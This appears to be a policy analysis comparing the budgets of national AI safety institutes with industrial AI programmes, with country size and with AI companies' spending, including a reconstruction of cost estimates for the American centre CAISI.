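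Money Today (2026) reported that the 2027 plan includes 250 billion won for "Everyone's AI", a new programme to make national AI services available to the whole population. Consortia led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao will run it. Another new programme provides 115.5 billion won for AI data centre materials, components and equipment. This spending resembles Japan's chip policy because it supports Korean suppliers who could sell the same products to data centres abroad.

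The National Growth Fund combines state-backed and private money for AI, chips and other industries. Much of what it provides is loans and investments, so it can't simply be added to the 9.9 trillion won.

### A budget of $450 a head

Some online encyclopedia entries list the Korean institute's budget as 10 to 20 million won a year, or about $6,800 to $13,500 at the exchange rate MLex used. Even if all of it went to the institute's 30 staff, each would receive only $225 to $450 a year.

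The writer may have meant billions of won. Ten to 20 billion won would be $6.8 million to $13.5 million, which is plausible for an institute of this size. Or the figure may have been in US dollars and somebody changed the currency without converting the number, in which case the budget would be about 15 to 30 billion won. The two ranges overlap only between 15 and 20 billion won, and without an official figure there is no good way to choose between them.

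Compared with the 2026 AI budget, the wrong figure would give a ratio between 1 to 495,000 and 1 to 990,000, which a reader who expects governments to neglect safety might not question. Changing million to billion would bring the ratio to between 1 to 495 and 1 to 990, but that correction would be a guess about someone else's mistake, so it is better to give no ratio for South Korea.

Errors like this are easy to make because Japanese and Korean budgets use units of 100 million, called *oku* in Japanese and *eok* in Korean. The Japanese institute's ¥8.8 billion appears in official papers as 88 *oku*, which a translator could misread as 88 million or 88 billion. Dividing a budget by the number of staff is a quick check that catches most errors of this size.

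Checking whether a figure looks plausible won't catch smaller currency errors. Parameter, a news site, reported the Australian institute's funding as US$29.9 million, but the government had announced A$29.9 million. The error overstates the sum by nearly half, yet the figure still looks reasonable for a small institute.

### Singapore: a grant older than the institute

Singapore gave the role of safety institute to an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government's digital regulator and promoter. The centre has a S$50 million grant from IMDA and the National Research Foundation that started on 1 October 2022. *Singapore to invest in and grow digital trust capabilities* (Aw) gives the grant period as five years, which is the basis for the commonly reported figure of S$10 million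 a year.

The grant began more than a year before any country had a safety institute, and the government intended it for a wider field. iTnews Asia's *Singapore launches centre to research digital trust technologies* listed privacy, identity, fairness and compliance among the subjects. The centre also trains researchers and helps companies use what they develop. So the S$10 million is the most the grant could provide for AI safety, and the institute's share could be much smaller. IMDA may add staff and testing work from its own budget, which would increase the institute's resources.

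Singapore emphasises science in its institute more than Japan or South Korea does. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page describes the institute's job as leading the country's AI testing and helping to fill gaps in global safety research. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* also lists joint research with foreign institutes, shared methods and training for specialists. The centre also has a commercial purpose, which is to strengthen Singapore's position as a trusted place for digital business.

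The best-sourced comparison is with public research funding. The government has set aside S$1 billion for AI research from 2025 to 2030, according to JTC's *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years*, after spending more than S$500 million from 2019 to 2023. The new funding averages S$200 million a year, or 20 times the centre's grant. The yearly research budget roughly doubled between the two periods, while the centre's grant has stayed the same.

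The two budgets overlap. Malay Mail (2026) lists responsible AI among the priorities for the S$1 billion, alongside resource-efficient AI and general-purpose AI. Both sums draw on the same national research plan, RIE2025. If the S$200 million a year included all of the centre's S$10 million, the ratio would barely change, to 1 to 19. Counting the responsible AI research as safety spending could change the ratio more. If that research took a tenth of the S$1 billion, Singapore would be spending S$20 million a year on it, twice the centre's annual grant, and the ratio of all such research to the rest would be far narrower than 1 to 20.

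The ratio also leaves out whatever Singapore spends on computing and on helping companies, so it compares the institute with AI research alone. It will be out of date once the grant ends, which should happen in September 2027, three years before the research programme ends. The institute will then need new money, which might well come out of the S$1 billion.

### Australia: A$29.9 million and a slow start

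Australia announced its institute, which is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, on 25 November 2025. According to a department transcript, industry minister Tim Ayres said the institute fulfilled a commitment Australia made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. He left the funding amount to the government's mid-year budget update.

Australia's AI safety institute has A$29.9 million over four years, but only A$3.5 million of that falls in the first year, as Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget*. The other three years average A$8.8 million. The average over all four years is A$7.5 million, more than twice the first-year budget.

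Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*, a list of the department's spending measures prepared for a senator, gives A$29.8 million for the institute and appears to include continuing money from 2029–30. Japan's institute has a much larger sum but no such assurance. The list also includes A$233.0 million to keep the national science agency, CSIRO, financially sound, nearly eight times the institute's money. CSIRO is a large organisation that already existed, so the comparison is weak evidence of how ministers rank AI safety.

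Ayres told the Senate that the institute would monitor and test AI and make recommendations, but would not regulate. The law firm Gadens went further in *Australia launches AI Safety Institute and releases National AI Plan*, describing the institute as making sure that companies comply with Australian law.

Australia's institute is part of the National AI Plan of December 2025, which is also meant to expand the country's AI industry. The clearest figure for industrial spending is the A$70 million for the AI Accelerator in the May 2026 budget (Dudley-Nicholson, 2026). That is 2.3 times the institute's four-year funding, if both sums cover the same period. The ratio is low mainly because the Accelerator is a single, modest scheme.

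Adding other digital spending would widen the ratio without making it a better comparison. The headline digital item in Mallesons' *Federal Budget 2026-27* is a A$654.3 million commitment to keep the government's digital identity system secure. Including it would take the ratio to about 1 to 24, but that spending is not meant to build an AI industry.

Critics have therefore mostly compared the institute with its foreign counterparts. Senator David Pocock pressed Ayres on the larger British and Canadian budgets, and Ayres replied that the institute would get "stronger and better over time". Kate Chaney claimed in Pearls and Irritations that the British institute gets 16 times as much funding as Australia's. Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian research centre, thought it fair to ask whether the budget was enough given how fast AI was developing.

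It is more difficult to decide what Australia needs an institute to do. A commentary on hey.paris points out that the British and American institutes can test models from companies in their own countries, while Australia imports its models. An Australian institute could test them again after release, contribute to foreign evaluations, or study how they behave in Australian conditions, for example with regional accents or Indigenous names. Studying Australian conditions is probably the cheapest option and the least likely to duplicate work done elsewhere.

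The institute's job advertisements suggest a much wider remit, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and the manipulation of information. Its head, Kate Conroy, has said she wants to deal with harms that already affect Australians as well as risks from the most advanced models. If each post cost A$200,000 a year with overheads, A$8.8 million would pay for 44 people, with nothing left for computing.

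## Comparing institutes with each other: rankings and adjustments for country size

Comparisons between institutes in different countries usually need to be adjusted for country size. This isn't necessary when comparing an institute with its own country's industrial programme, because a large country can afford more of both. Of the seven institutes with usable budget figures, Britain's AISI has the largest budget, and Singapore's institute may have the largest per head of population. The American institute, CAISI, ranks fifth in dollars, and sixth or last after adjusting for population or GDP.

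### The ranking of 2024

In September 2024 the Center for AI Policy ranked safety institutes by the total funding their governments had announced and put the United States last, with $10 million. Its figures came from the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, which listed £100 million for the UK, €46.5 million for the EU's AI Office, C$50 million for Canada and S$50 million for Singapore.

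These totals cover different periods. Canada's and Singapore's were each for five years, or about $7 million a year at 2024 exchange rates. The EU's comes to about $10 million a year if it also covered five years, as the Center assumed. The American $10 million was for a single year, so the US roughly tied with the EU and was ahead of Canada and Singapore. The Center acknowledged this, calling the American budget "middling at best" once annualised.

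Britain came first either way, but by an uncertain margin. The Centre for Future Generations described Britain's £100 million in one place as funding "secured until 2030" and in another as an initial investment, with a separate commitment to maintain yearly funding until 2030. The £100 million comes to about £14 million a year if spread over seven years, or £50 million a year if spread over two.

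The EU's second place in the ranking of totals is also doubtful. The Centre for Future Generations argued that the AI Office is not really a safety institute and noted that its €46.5 million came from existing budgets.

*Highlights for Responsible AI from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal*, by Kraprayoon, Anderson-Samways and colleagues, describes the same £100 million as "more than ten times" the American allocation. If the British money lasted two years, Britain's yearly funding was about six times the American figure.

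The Center for AI Policy argued more convincingly that the US spends little on safety relative to its private AI investment, which the center measured with Stanford's AI Index. American companies attracted about $67 billion in 2023 and British ones about $4 billion. For every $1,000 of that investment, the American institute had about 15 cents a year and the British one up to $16.

Since then Canada and Japan have increased their institutes' funding and Australia has founded one, while the American ceiling is still $10 million.

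### One-eighth of the British budget

The Associated Press investigation that ABC News published in November 2026 put CAISSI's $10 million a year at "about one-eighth" of its British counterpart's budget. That is correct for 2026/27, the current year, in which AISI has £60 million, or $80 million at the rate of about $1.34 to the pound that Hürriyet Daily News used in October. Using AISI's 2025/26 budget of £66 million, the fraction would be closer to one-ninth.

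The exchange rate matters little here. The fraction rounds to one-eighth at any rate between $1.25 and $1.41 to the pound.

CAISI's budget as a fraction of AISI's will probably change soon. If HM Treasury gives AISI the extra £120 million evenly over three years, AISI's budget will rise to £100 million a year, and CAISI's $10 million will be about one-thirteenth of that. If Congress also gives CAISI the $27 million the president requested, the fraction will be about one-fifth.

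### The $850 million claim

IFP calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the UK's spending on AISI as a share of "total government budget". Using total government spending for both countries gives a much lower figure.

The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Brief guide to the public finances* (2026) forecasts UK public spending of £1,449 billion in 2026/27. AISI's £60 million is 0.0041 percent of that, or about £1 in every £24,000. The same share of US federal spending, roughly $7.4 trillion a year, would be about $310 million.

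That comparison slightly understates Britain's relative spending, because the British total includes local councils while the American one leaves out states and cities. Including state and city spending raises the American total to roughly $11 trillion and the equivalent budget to $460 million, which is still only a little over half of IFP's figure.

| How AISI's £60 million is scaled up | American equivalent |
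|---|---|
| Share of all UK public spending, applied to US federal spending | $310 million |
| By population | $400 million |
| Share of all UK public spending, applied to US federal, state and local spending | $460 million |
| By GDP | $590 million |
| Share of UK departments' day-to-day spending, applied to all US federal spending | $800 million |

Only the last row comes close to the published figure. The Office for Budget Responsibility expects British departments to spend £555 billion on day-to-day costs, 38 percent of all public spending. Using that base with AISI's £66 million for 2025/26 gives $880 million, so the published figure lies between the results for the two years. IFP does not explain the calculation in its text, but probably did it this way.

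If so, the two totals cover different spending. The American total includes state pensions, other benefits, debt interest and capital investment, all of which the £555 billion excludes. Social Security and debt interest are among the largest items in the American total.

The corrected figure of $310 million still supports IFP's argument, though less strongly. It is 31 times CAISSI's appropriation and almost four times the $84 million that IFP recommends. IFP based its recommendation on the centre's tasks and used the $850 million figure only to show that its request was modest.

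### Sixteen times Australia's funding

Kate Chaney wrote in Pearls and Irritations that the British institute receives 16 times more funding than Australia's, apparently comparing annual averages. The Australian average is A$7.5 million a year, and Dudley-Nicholson reported the British budget as A$120 million a year, exactly 16 times as much. That is AISI's usual £60 million converted at two Australian dollars to the pound, not the £120 million that the British government added in October.

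AISI's budget as a multiple of the Australian institute's varies a lot from year to year, because Australia's institute started slowly. In 2025–26 Australia's institute had A$3.5 million and AISI had £66 million, about 38 times as much. Australia's budget will average A$8.8 million a year over the next three years, which lowers the multiple to 14, or to 23 if AISI's budget grows to £100 million.

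Britain also has about two and a half times as many people. Per head, its institute gets six to seven times as much as Australia's. Matching Britain per head would cost Australia about A$49 million a year, half of the A$100 million Chaney wants. Matching AISI's share of public spending would cost about A$30 million a year, based on the A$735 billion federal budget she cites. Australia is spending about A$30 million over four years. The annual estimate is somewhat too low because the British total includes hospitals and schools, which are mostly paid for by the states in Australia.

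Senator David Pocock's comparison with Canada is less convincing. When he raised it, Canada's institute had C$50 million over five years, more than Australia's in total and per year. Per head, their funding was almost identical, at about 26 Australian cents a year. The money Canada promised in June 2026 has since put its figure above Australia's.

Chaney also argued that AISI gets early access to models because of its funding. There is some anecdotal support for this. AI companies told the Centre for Future Generations that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work, and money helps an institute do good work. However, it is unknown how much Australia would need to spend to get the same access, and the companies might prefer to deal with only a few governments.

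### How the ranking changes with the base

The table below uses the latest yearly figures and round numbers for population and GDP. It converts currencies to US dollars at $1.34 per pound, $1.18 per euro, $0.72 per Canadian dollar, $0.67 per Australian dollar, $0.78 per Singapore dollar and 155 yen per US dollar. France and South Korea are missing because neither has a reliable budget figure.

| Institute | Yearly money | Per head | Per $1 million of GDP |
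|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $80 million | $1.18 | $19 |
| Japan | $57 million, one-off | 46 cents | $13 |
| Canada | $14 million | 35 cents | $6 |
| EU AI Office | $11 million | 2 cents | 50 cents |
| United States | $10 million | 3 cents | 30 cents |
| Singapore | $8 million | $1.30 | $14 |
| Australia | $6 million | 21 cents | $3 |

The Canadian figure assumes that the new C$50 million lasts five years, and the Australian figure is the average for the three years after the first. Japan would fall far in the rankings if its ¥8.8 billion were not renewed. Singapore's figure is the grant for the whole Digital Trust Centre, so Singapore would lose first place per head if less than about 90% of the grant went to AI safety. The EU ranks low partly because its figure excludes what member states such as France spend on their own testing.

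The unadjusted figures are the best guide to what an institute can do. Testing a model costs a government about the same whether its country has six million people or 340 million. A $20 million set of evaluations would cost about $3.40 per person in Singapore and 6 cents per person in the United States. Small countries therefore have to spend more per person to get the same capability, and a high figure per person does not mean a strong institute.

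Dividing an institute's budget by population gives spending per person protected, while dividing it by GDP shows spending relative to what the country can afford. Stanford HAI used GDP to compare industrial programmes, calculating that Britain's AI investment was more than three times as large, relative to GDP, as the $2.6 billion that an American task force had recommended for research computing. The comparison favoured the US, because Congress had not provided the money.

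An institute's budget as a share of government spending comes closer to measuring priorities, since it shows how much of the money a government controls goes to the institute. But that share also depends on what else the state pays for. If Britain moved its health service to private insurance, AISI's share of public spending would rise without any change in AI policy.

Private AI investment indicates how much AI development is happening in a country, and so how much a government might need to examine. But investment is volatile, and if it doubled everywhere next year, every institute's ratio of budget to investment would halve with no change in its budget. Investment is also a poor measure of a country's exposure to AI, because people use models developed abroad, as Australians do with American models.

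Dividing each institute's budget by the number of leading AI companies in its country reflects the testing workload more directly, but it can't produce a ranking because most countries in the table have no such company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American, so CAISI has about $3.3 million for each of them. Britain has one leading company or none, depending on whether Google DeepMind is assigned to the country of its headquarters or of its owner.

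### Whether the host country should pay most

The Associated Press noted that Britain, which has the larger institute, is "far less celebrated for its frontier technologies" than the US. Many people would expect the US to have the larger institute, because it gets most of the tax revenue and jobs that the leading companies generate and can pass laws that bind them. The US also has the most to offer as a tester, because few other governments have the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon.

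The case against adjusting for country size is that safety research is useful to everyone, whoever pays for it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) applies the economic idea of a public good, something people can use without leaving less for others and can't easily be kept from using. If British evaluators find that a model's safeguards fail and the developer repairs them, users in every country are safer. On this view, it matters little which government paid, and ten institutes with AISI's budget would together spend about $800 million a year, partly on repeating each other's tests.

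Governments share some of what they learn. The AI Security Institute informs "allied governments" about new capabilities and risks. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says an agreement with Britain covers information on AI risks, good testing practice and joint research. Australia can therefore learn something from British tests of models that its own institute has not been able to examine.

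But sharing with allies is selective. A government can withhold results, and companies that provide access in confidence may insist that it does. Economists call such a benefit a club good, because members can share it without using it up but can keep others out. The repaired safeguard is closer to a true public good than the test report is. Staff and computing can't be shared this way, as Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge, because a researcher who joins one institute is not available to another.

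If safety work is a public good that benefits everyone, each government is tempted to let the others pay. Blomquist and colleagues note that such a good can still get funded if one state gains enough from it to pay for it alone. The United States is the obvious candidate because it has the most to lose if an accident discredits its AI industry, and even $310 million would be a trivial part of the federal budget. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that treating safety as a shared responsibility must not reduce the accountability of the states and companies with the most influence.

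Countries can use each other's results, which is a good reason for Australia or Canada to have a smaller institute than Britain's, but a poor reason for the United States to have one. British taxpayers currently fund much of the government testing of American models, and the US would have little to replace it with if a British government cut AISI's budget. An American institute would also give the world a second opinion on the most important tests, which is worth some duplication. American funding still needn't be proportional to GDP or private investment, because the cost of testing three companies' models doesn't grow with either.

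AI companies, rather than taxpayers, could also pay for evaluations. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund for outside evaluations, started by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Pooling the money would make an evaluator less dependent on the company it is testing. But the evaluator would still depend on the industry as a whole and would lack a government's access to secret information about weapons and attackers, so the fund could more easily supplement public institutes than replace them.

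## What the institutes' assigned work would cost

An analyst can list an institute's tasks and estimate what they would cost, instead of comparing its budget with an industrial programme's. European critics did a simple version of this when they estimated how many staff the AI Office needed. The most detailed estimates are for the American centre, CAISI. IFP estimated that CAISI's work would cost $84 million a year, more than eight times the centre's 2026 appropriation. Other American think tanks have proposed budgets from $50 million to $155 million.

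### How IFP reached $84 million

The Institute for Progress (IFP) newsletter *IFP Update* (2026) credits the estimate to Jonah Weinbaum and Arthur Tellis. They took the centre's tasks from Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June 2025 announcement and the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, lists 15 tasks the plan gives the centre in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from testing models for biological and chemical risks to helping run hackathons. As IFP acknowledges, the plan only recommends these tasks, so the centre has no legal duty to carry them out.

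IFP sorted the work into four groups and assumed everyone would earn $195,200, the top of the main federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplied this salary by 1.8, a ratio based on NIST's accounts, to cover benefits and other running costs. Each employee therefore costs about $351,000. Dividing each group's published cost by that figure gives almost exactly a whole number of people.

| Part of the budget | Staff | Cost per year |
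|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | 10 | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | 70 | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | 39 | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | 29 | $10.2 million |
| Leadership, operations and other support | 36 | $12.6 million |
| Further overhead, 10% of staff costs | | $6.5 million |
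| Contracts and grants, 10% of staff costs and overhead | | $7.1 million |
| Computing, 8% of staff costs and overhead | | $5.7 million |
| Total | 184 | $83.9 million |

The four groups add up to only $52.0 million. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a later article by IFP researchers Fist, Khan and colleagues, gives a total of 184 staff, which implies 36 support staff. With them included, the cost is 184 × $195,200 × 1.8 × 1.10 × 1.18 = $83.9 million.

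The number of support staff is the only part that doesn't fit well. IFP describes a ratio of six to ten technical staff per support worker, which would mean 15 to 25 support staff for the other 148 people. IFP may have applied the ratio separately to each kind of support team. With 25 support staff, the total would be $79 million.

The equipped centre costs about $456,000 per employee, including overhead, contracts and computing. That seems realistic. At this rate, CAISSI's $10 million would pay for 22 people, and the America First Policy Institute puts CAISSI's staff at 20 to 30. NIST's request for 2027 comes to about $470,000 for each new post, although NIST plans to spend less of it on pay.

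IFP also priced a limited centre at $26 million, enough for about 57 people at the same rates. The centre would test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks and write basic standards. It would have no capacity for hackathons or joint research with the Pentagon's research agency, and little capacity to shape what the intelligence services collect on foreign AI. The president's $27 million request for 2027 is close to IFP's price for this limited centre.

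### A secure facility and wider duties

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* (2025) proposes a bigger body called CAISI+, which would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Over five years at full size, CAISI+ would cost $490 million to $1.05 billion in total, and IFP's equipped centre would cost $420 million.

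Much of the difference probably comes from a secure computing facility. Some tests require a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The Federation therefore wants a site that is disconnected from outside networks and could withstand attacks by foreign states. IFP's budget has no line for such a building. IFP also expects other agencies to help develop tests that need expertise in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so those agencies would bear part of the cost.

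The Federation would also give the centre more to do than IFP would. Its director would warn the president directly about severe AI threats and could call emergency meetings of senior security officials. The centre would fund and conduct research on keeping AI systems under control, whereas IFP allows for only a small team to collaborate on such work.

These duties help explain the higher running costs. The Federation wants 80 to 150 technical staff. If these are the researchers and security specialists in its staffing plan, they make up 65 to 75 percent of the workforce, which implies a total workforce of roughly 107 to 231 people. At IFP's cost per employee, that workforce would cost $49 million to $105 million a year. The remaining $18 million to $50 million in running costs would presumably pay for outside research and for running the secure site.

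The government could postpone much of the setup cost by starting in Department of Energy facilities and building the dedicated site in stages, as the Federation of American Scientists suggests. The centre would still need a secure site of some kind to hold companies' model weights safely, however many staff it had.

### Pay, headcount and computing

A third estimate, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) from the Center for a New American Security, comes to $59.2 million a year. It budgets for 100 staff at $342,000 each, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing. It is lower than IFP's estimate because it assumes fewer staff. With 184 staff and everything else unchanged, the total would be $88 million, slightly more than IFP's.

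Changing one assumption at a time in IFP's model gives the following totals.

| Assumption changed | Total per year | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | $84 million | |
| Average salary of $160,000 | $69 million | −18% |
| Average salary of $250,600 | $108 million | +28% |
| 100 staff instead of 184 | $46 million | −46% |
| No further 10% overhead | $76 million | −9% |
| Computing at 16% instead of 8% | $90 million | +7% |
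| Computing at 50% instead of 8% | $114 million | +36% |

The lower salary is roughly what NIST offers for its new technical posts, and the higher is the most that staff on the main federal pay scale can normally earn, including bonuses. IFP admits that a flat salary overstates the pay of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. The additional overhead may also count some costs twice, because the 1.8 multiplier already includes running costs.

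Within the range of the published proposals, headcount affects the cost most. Computing affects it little unless IFP's estimate is off by several times, which it could be. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that letting AI agents use more computing power in a test changes how capable they appear and how fast AI seems to be improving. An evaluator with a small computing budget could therefore underestimate a model. Tying computing spending to payroll is also crude, because the computing needed depends on how many models the centre tests and how thoroughly.

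The Federation cites a proposal for a secure testing cluster of 128 to 512 advanced chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, running the cluster all year would cost $2.2 million to $9.0 million. IFP's $5.7 million is within that range, although the $2 price excludes the extra security.

The British institute's spending suggests that IFP may have budgeted too little for non-staff costs. AISI's £60 million is up to $800,000 for each of its 100 or more technical staff. IFP's proposal comes to about $570,000 each if all 148 people in its four groups count as technical. An American centre that gave grants and ran tests on the British scale would need more money or fewer people than IFP proposes.

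### Estimates by people who want a bigger centre

IFP and the Federation both campaign for a larger centre. IFP also consulted members of AI evaluation organisations, which know the work well but could win contracts from a larger centre. So nobody involved had much reason to look for the cheapest way to do each task. The figures may still be right, and IFP published its calculations in a spreadsheet so that others could check them.

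The task list can also grow. By August 2026 Fist and colleagues, who include both people who made the original estimate, were calling $84 million a "minimum bar". They wanted the centre to place staff inside AI companies, advise on export controls, write guidelines for managing rapid AI progress and help lead a consortium on verifying how countries use AI chips. The $84 million does not cover all of these jobs, though some may be worth doing. Fist and colleagues also consider the centre's autonomy and its access to senior officials more important than its size.

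Some of IFP's assumptions instead lower its cost estimate. It budgets few people for testing general capabilities, because companies already do this well, and says that research on back doors could use many more staff. It also expects tests to last for many years before they need major updates, which seems optimistic when new models quickly solve tests that earlier models failed.

The proposals from different political camps are fairly close in cost. The America First Policy Institute recommends $50 million to $100 million a year, without itemising the costs. At a hearing in July 2026, Jay Obernolte estimated the eventual need at about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because IFP and *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* both start from the top of the federal pay scale and add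 80 percent, and most of the proposals rely on the same Action Plan.

### How fast an institute can grow

Growing from about 25 people to 184 would make CAISSI seven times as large. The British institute has grown from 23 technical researchers in its early months, in 2023 and 2024, to more than 100. At a similar growth rate, CAISSI would have about 110 staff after three years.

If Congress gave the centre $84 million next year and the centre doubled its staff to 50, those employees would cost $23 million at IFP's rates, including their share of contracts and computing. The centre would have to spend the other $61 million on more outside work or save it for later years. Contractors can start sooner than new employees, but the centre needs its own experts to judge the contractors' work.

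Federal pay is an obstacle to recruitment. According to the America First Policy Institute, the median software engineer at an AI company earns more than $500,000, and people who join the government may have to sell their shares in technology companies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the July hearing that the centre could use more resources but that testers were hard to recruit. He wants skilled people to come for "tours of duty" rather than whole careers.

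But institutes can still grow under pay limits, and Britain's AISI has built a large technical team. According to a British job advertisement copied by Jobs Radar, most AISI offers are between £65,000 and £145,000, or about $87,000 to $194,000. The top of that range is almost the same as the normal American limit. It may help that AISI can depart from the usual civil service pay framework and that its London recruits probably have fewer offers at Californian salaries.

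There is also some interest in working for the American government. The US Tech Force, a federal programme that places technical staff in agencies for one or two years, drew 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month for about 1,000 places. Few of those people are likely to be qualified to test advanced models, but CAISI would need fewer than 200. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes another route, a research centre that could avoid some of the federal hiring rules.

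Turnover may be a more immediate problem than pay. ABC News reported in November that staff had left CAISSI, without saying how many. Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026) named the director who quit in July as Chris Fall. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Three people would be at least a tenth of a staff of 20 to 30. They might continue similar work at the White House, but the centre would have fewer experienced people to train recruits.

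There seems to be no public figure for CAISI's vacancies or for how much of its yearly $10 million it leaves unspent. The nearest evidence covers all of NIST's AI work, for which NIST committed about three-quarters of its available money in 2025. The centre's modernisation loan also arrived slowly. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* reports that by November 2025, 16 months after the award, NIST had received almost 60 percent of the $10 million and repaid 20 percent. Neither figure shows that the centre could not use more money, since late budgets and slow transfers can delay spending even when there is plenty to do.

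The EU's AI Office and Japan's institute have been slow to hire too. CAISI would probably benefit more from a budget that rises over three or four years than from the full $84 million at once, provided Congress committed to the later increases early enough for the centre to offer lasting jobs.

### What a price list can settle

At IFP's rates, another $10 million a year would pay for roughly 22 people, including their computing and contracts. With that estimate, Congress could ask which tests those people would run and whether another agency already runs them. A comparison with chip subsidies can't show what the extra money would buy, because the cost of testing a model does not depend on what the government pays for factories.

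Comparing the centre's budget with chip spending can mislead readers about whether the centre has enough money. If CAISI had received the full $84 million that IFP asked for, the ratio of its 2026 budget to that year's chip appropriation would have been 1 to 79 instead of 1 to 660. Many readers would still take 1 to 79 as a sign of neglect.

The comparison with chip subsidies is better than a price list of the institute's tasks for questions about affordability and political choice. A government that can find $6.6 billion for chips in one year could find $84 million for testing if it wanted to. If the ratio is calculated the same way each year, it also shows whether safety funding is keeping up with industry funding, and people don't have to agree on the institute's tasks to use it. A price list can't show that, or whether the tasks are worth their cost. Someone who thinks companies should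 do most of the testing, for example, could accept every number in IFP's model and still prefer the $26 million centre.

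## Institute budgets beside AI companies' training costs and safety staff

Anthropic spends as much on computing every 18 hours as Britain's AISI receives in a year. Any institute's budget looks tiny beside an AI company's spending, but institutes don't have to build the models they test. When AISI ran its hardest hacking test on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, a typical attempt cost $168.

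An institute pays to build tests, employ experts and run each model many times. Some of these costs rise as models improve, and AI companies can easily outbid a government for the experts.

### What it costs to train a leading model

Companies rarely publish the cost of a training run, so researchers estimate it. One method starts with the number of calculations the run needed and works out the price of that much chip time. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, use this formula:

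cost = calculations ÷ (chip's top speed per second × share of that speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A training run of 5 × 10²⁵ calculations would take 56 million chip-hours and cost $112 million if each chip had a top speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, averaged 25 percent of that speed and rented for $2 an hour. Denain and Wu consider average speeds of 15 to 35 percent of the maximum and rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour likely. Within those ranges, the same run could cost between $60 million and $281 million.

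Another method counts the value the chips lose during the run, plus electricity. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts such estimates from Epoch AI's database. The most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023 prices, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's.

Such figures cover only the final run and leave out the experiments before it, as Our World in Data notes in *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems*. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about 10 percent going to the final runs of models it released and the rest to experiments, artificial training data and other research. The share spent on final runs was 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their research computing costs when they went public. All three companies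 spent most of this money on other work, though they are a small sample.

Computing figures also exclude salaries. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The full cost of a new model can be more than ten times the published "training cost".

### Company spending and revenue

More recent figures cover whole companies. Josh You writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending probably includes running models for customers as well as developing them.

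Anthropic's operating expenses for the third quarter were $17.5 billion and its revenue was $17 billion, according to the company's stock market filing, as reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The expenses cover everything the company does, including $2 billion of non-cash charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations. Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

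Reported yearly revenues can also mislead. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's at more than $40 billion in August and Anthropic's at a reported $65 billion by the end of July, but both figures extrapolate recent revenue to a full year. The growth rates that Nolan gives imply that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, half the extrapolated figure.

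The table compares these amounts with AISI's £60 million a year, or about $80 million.

| Company figure | Amount | Period | Ratio of AISI's budget to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's final training runs | $500 million | 2024 | 1 to 6 |
| OpenAI's research computing | $5 billion | 2024 | 1 to 63 |
| Anthropic's computing | $40 billion | Third quarter of 2026 × 4 | 1 to 500 |
| Anthropic's revenue | $68 billion | Third quarter of 2026 × 4 | 1 to 850 |
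| Anthropic's operating expenses | $70 billion | Third quarter of 2026 × 4 | 1 to 875 |
| Anthropic's spending commitments | $895 billion | Several years | 1 to 11,200 |

Each ratio is eight times as large for CAISSI, which has $10 million a year. The comparison in the last row is again flawed because it sets a multi-year total against a yearly budget. Operating expenses are the closest equivalent to an institute's budget because both cover all spending in a period, but most of a company's expenses are unrelated to testing.

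Comparing an institute's budget with what companies spend on testing their own models would be more useful, but companies don't seem to publish that figure. Epoch AI could not even separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other spending in 2025, and had to rely on press reports for the totals.

### Who counts as safety staff

Headcounts are also hard to compare because companies have no common definition of safety staff. The researchers who train a model to follow instructions may also train it to refuse dangerous requests, so their work makes it both more useful and safer. Security engineers prevent theft of the model, which reduces harm if criminals could misuse it, but a company would protect such valuable property anyway.

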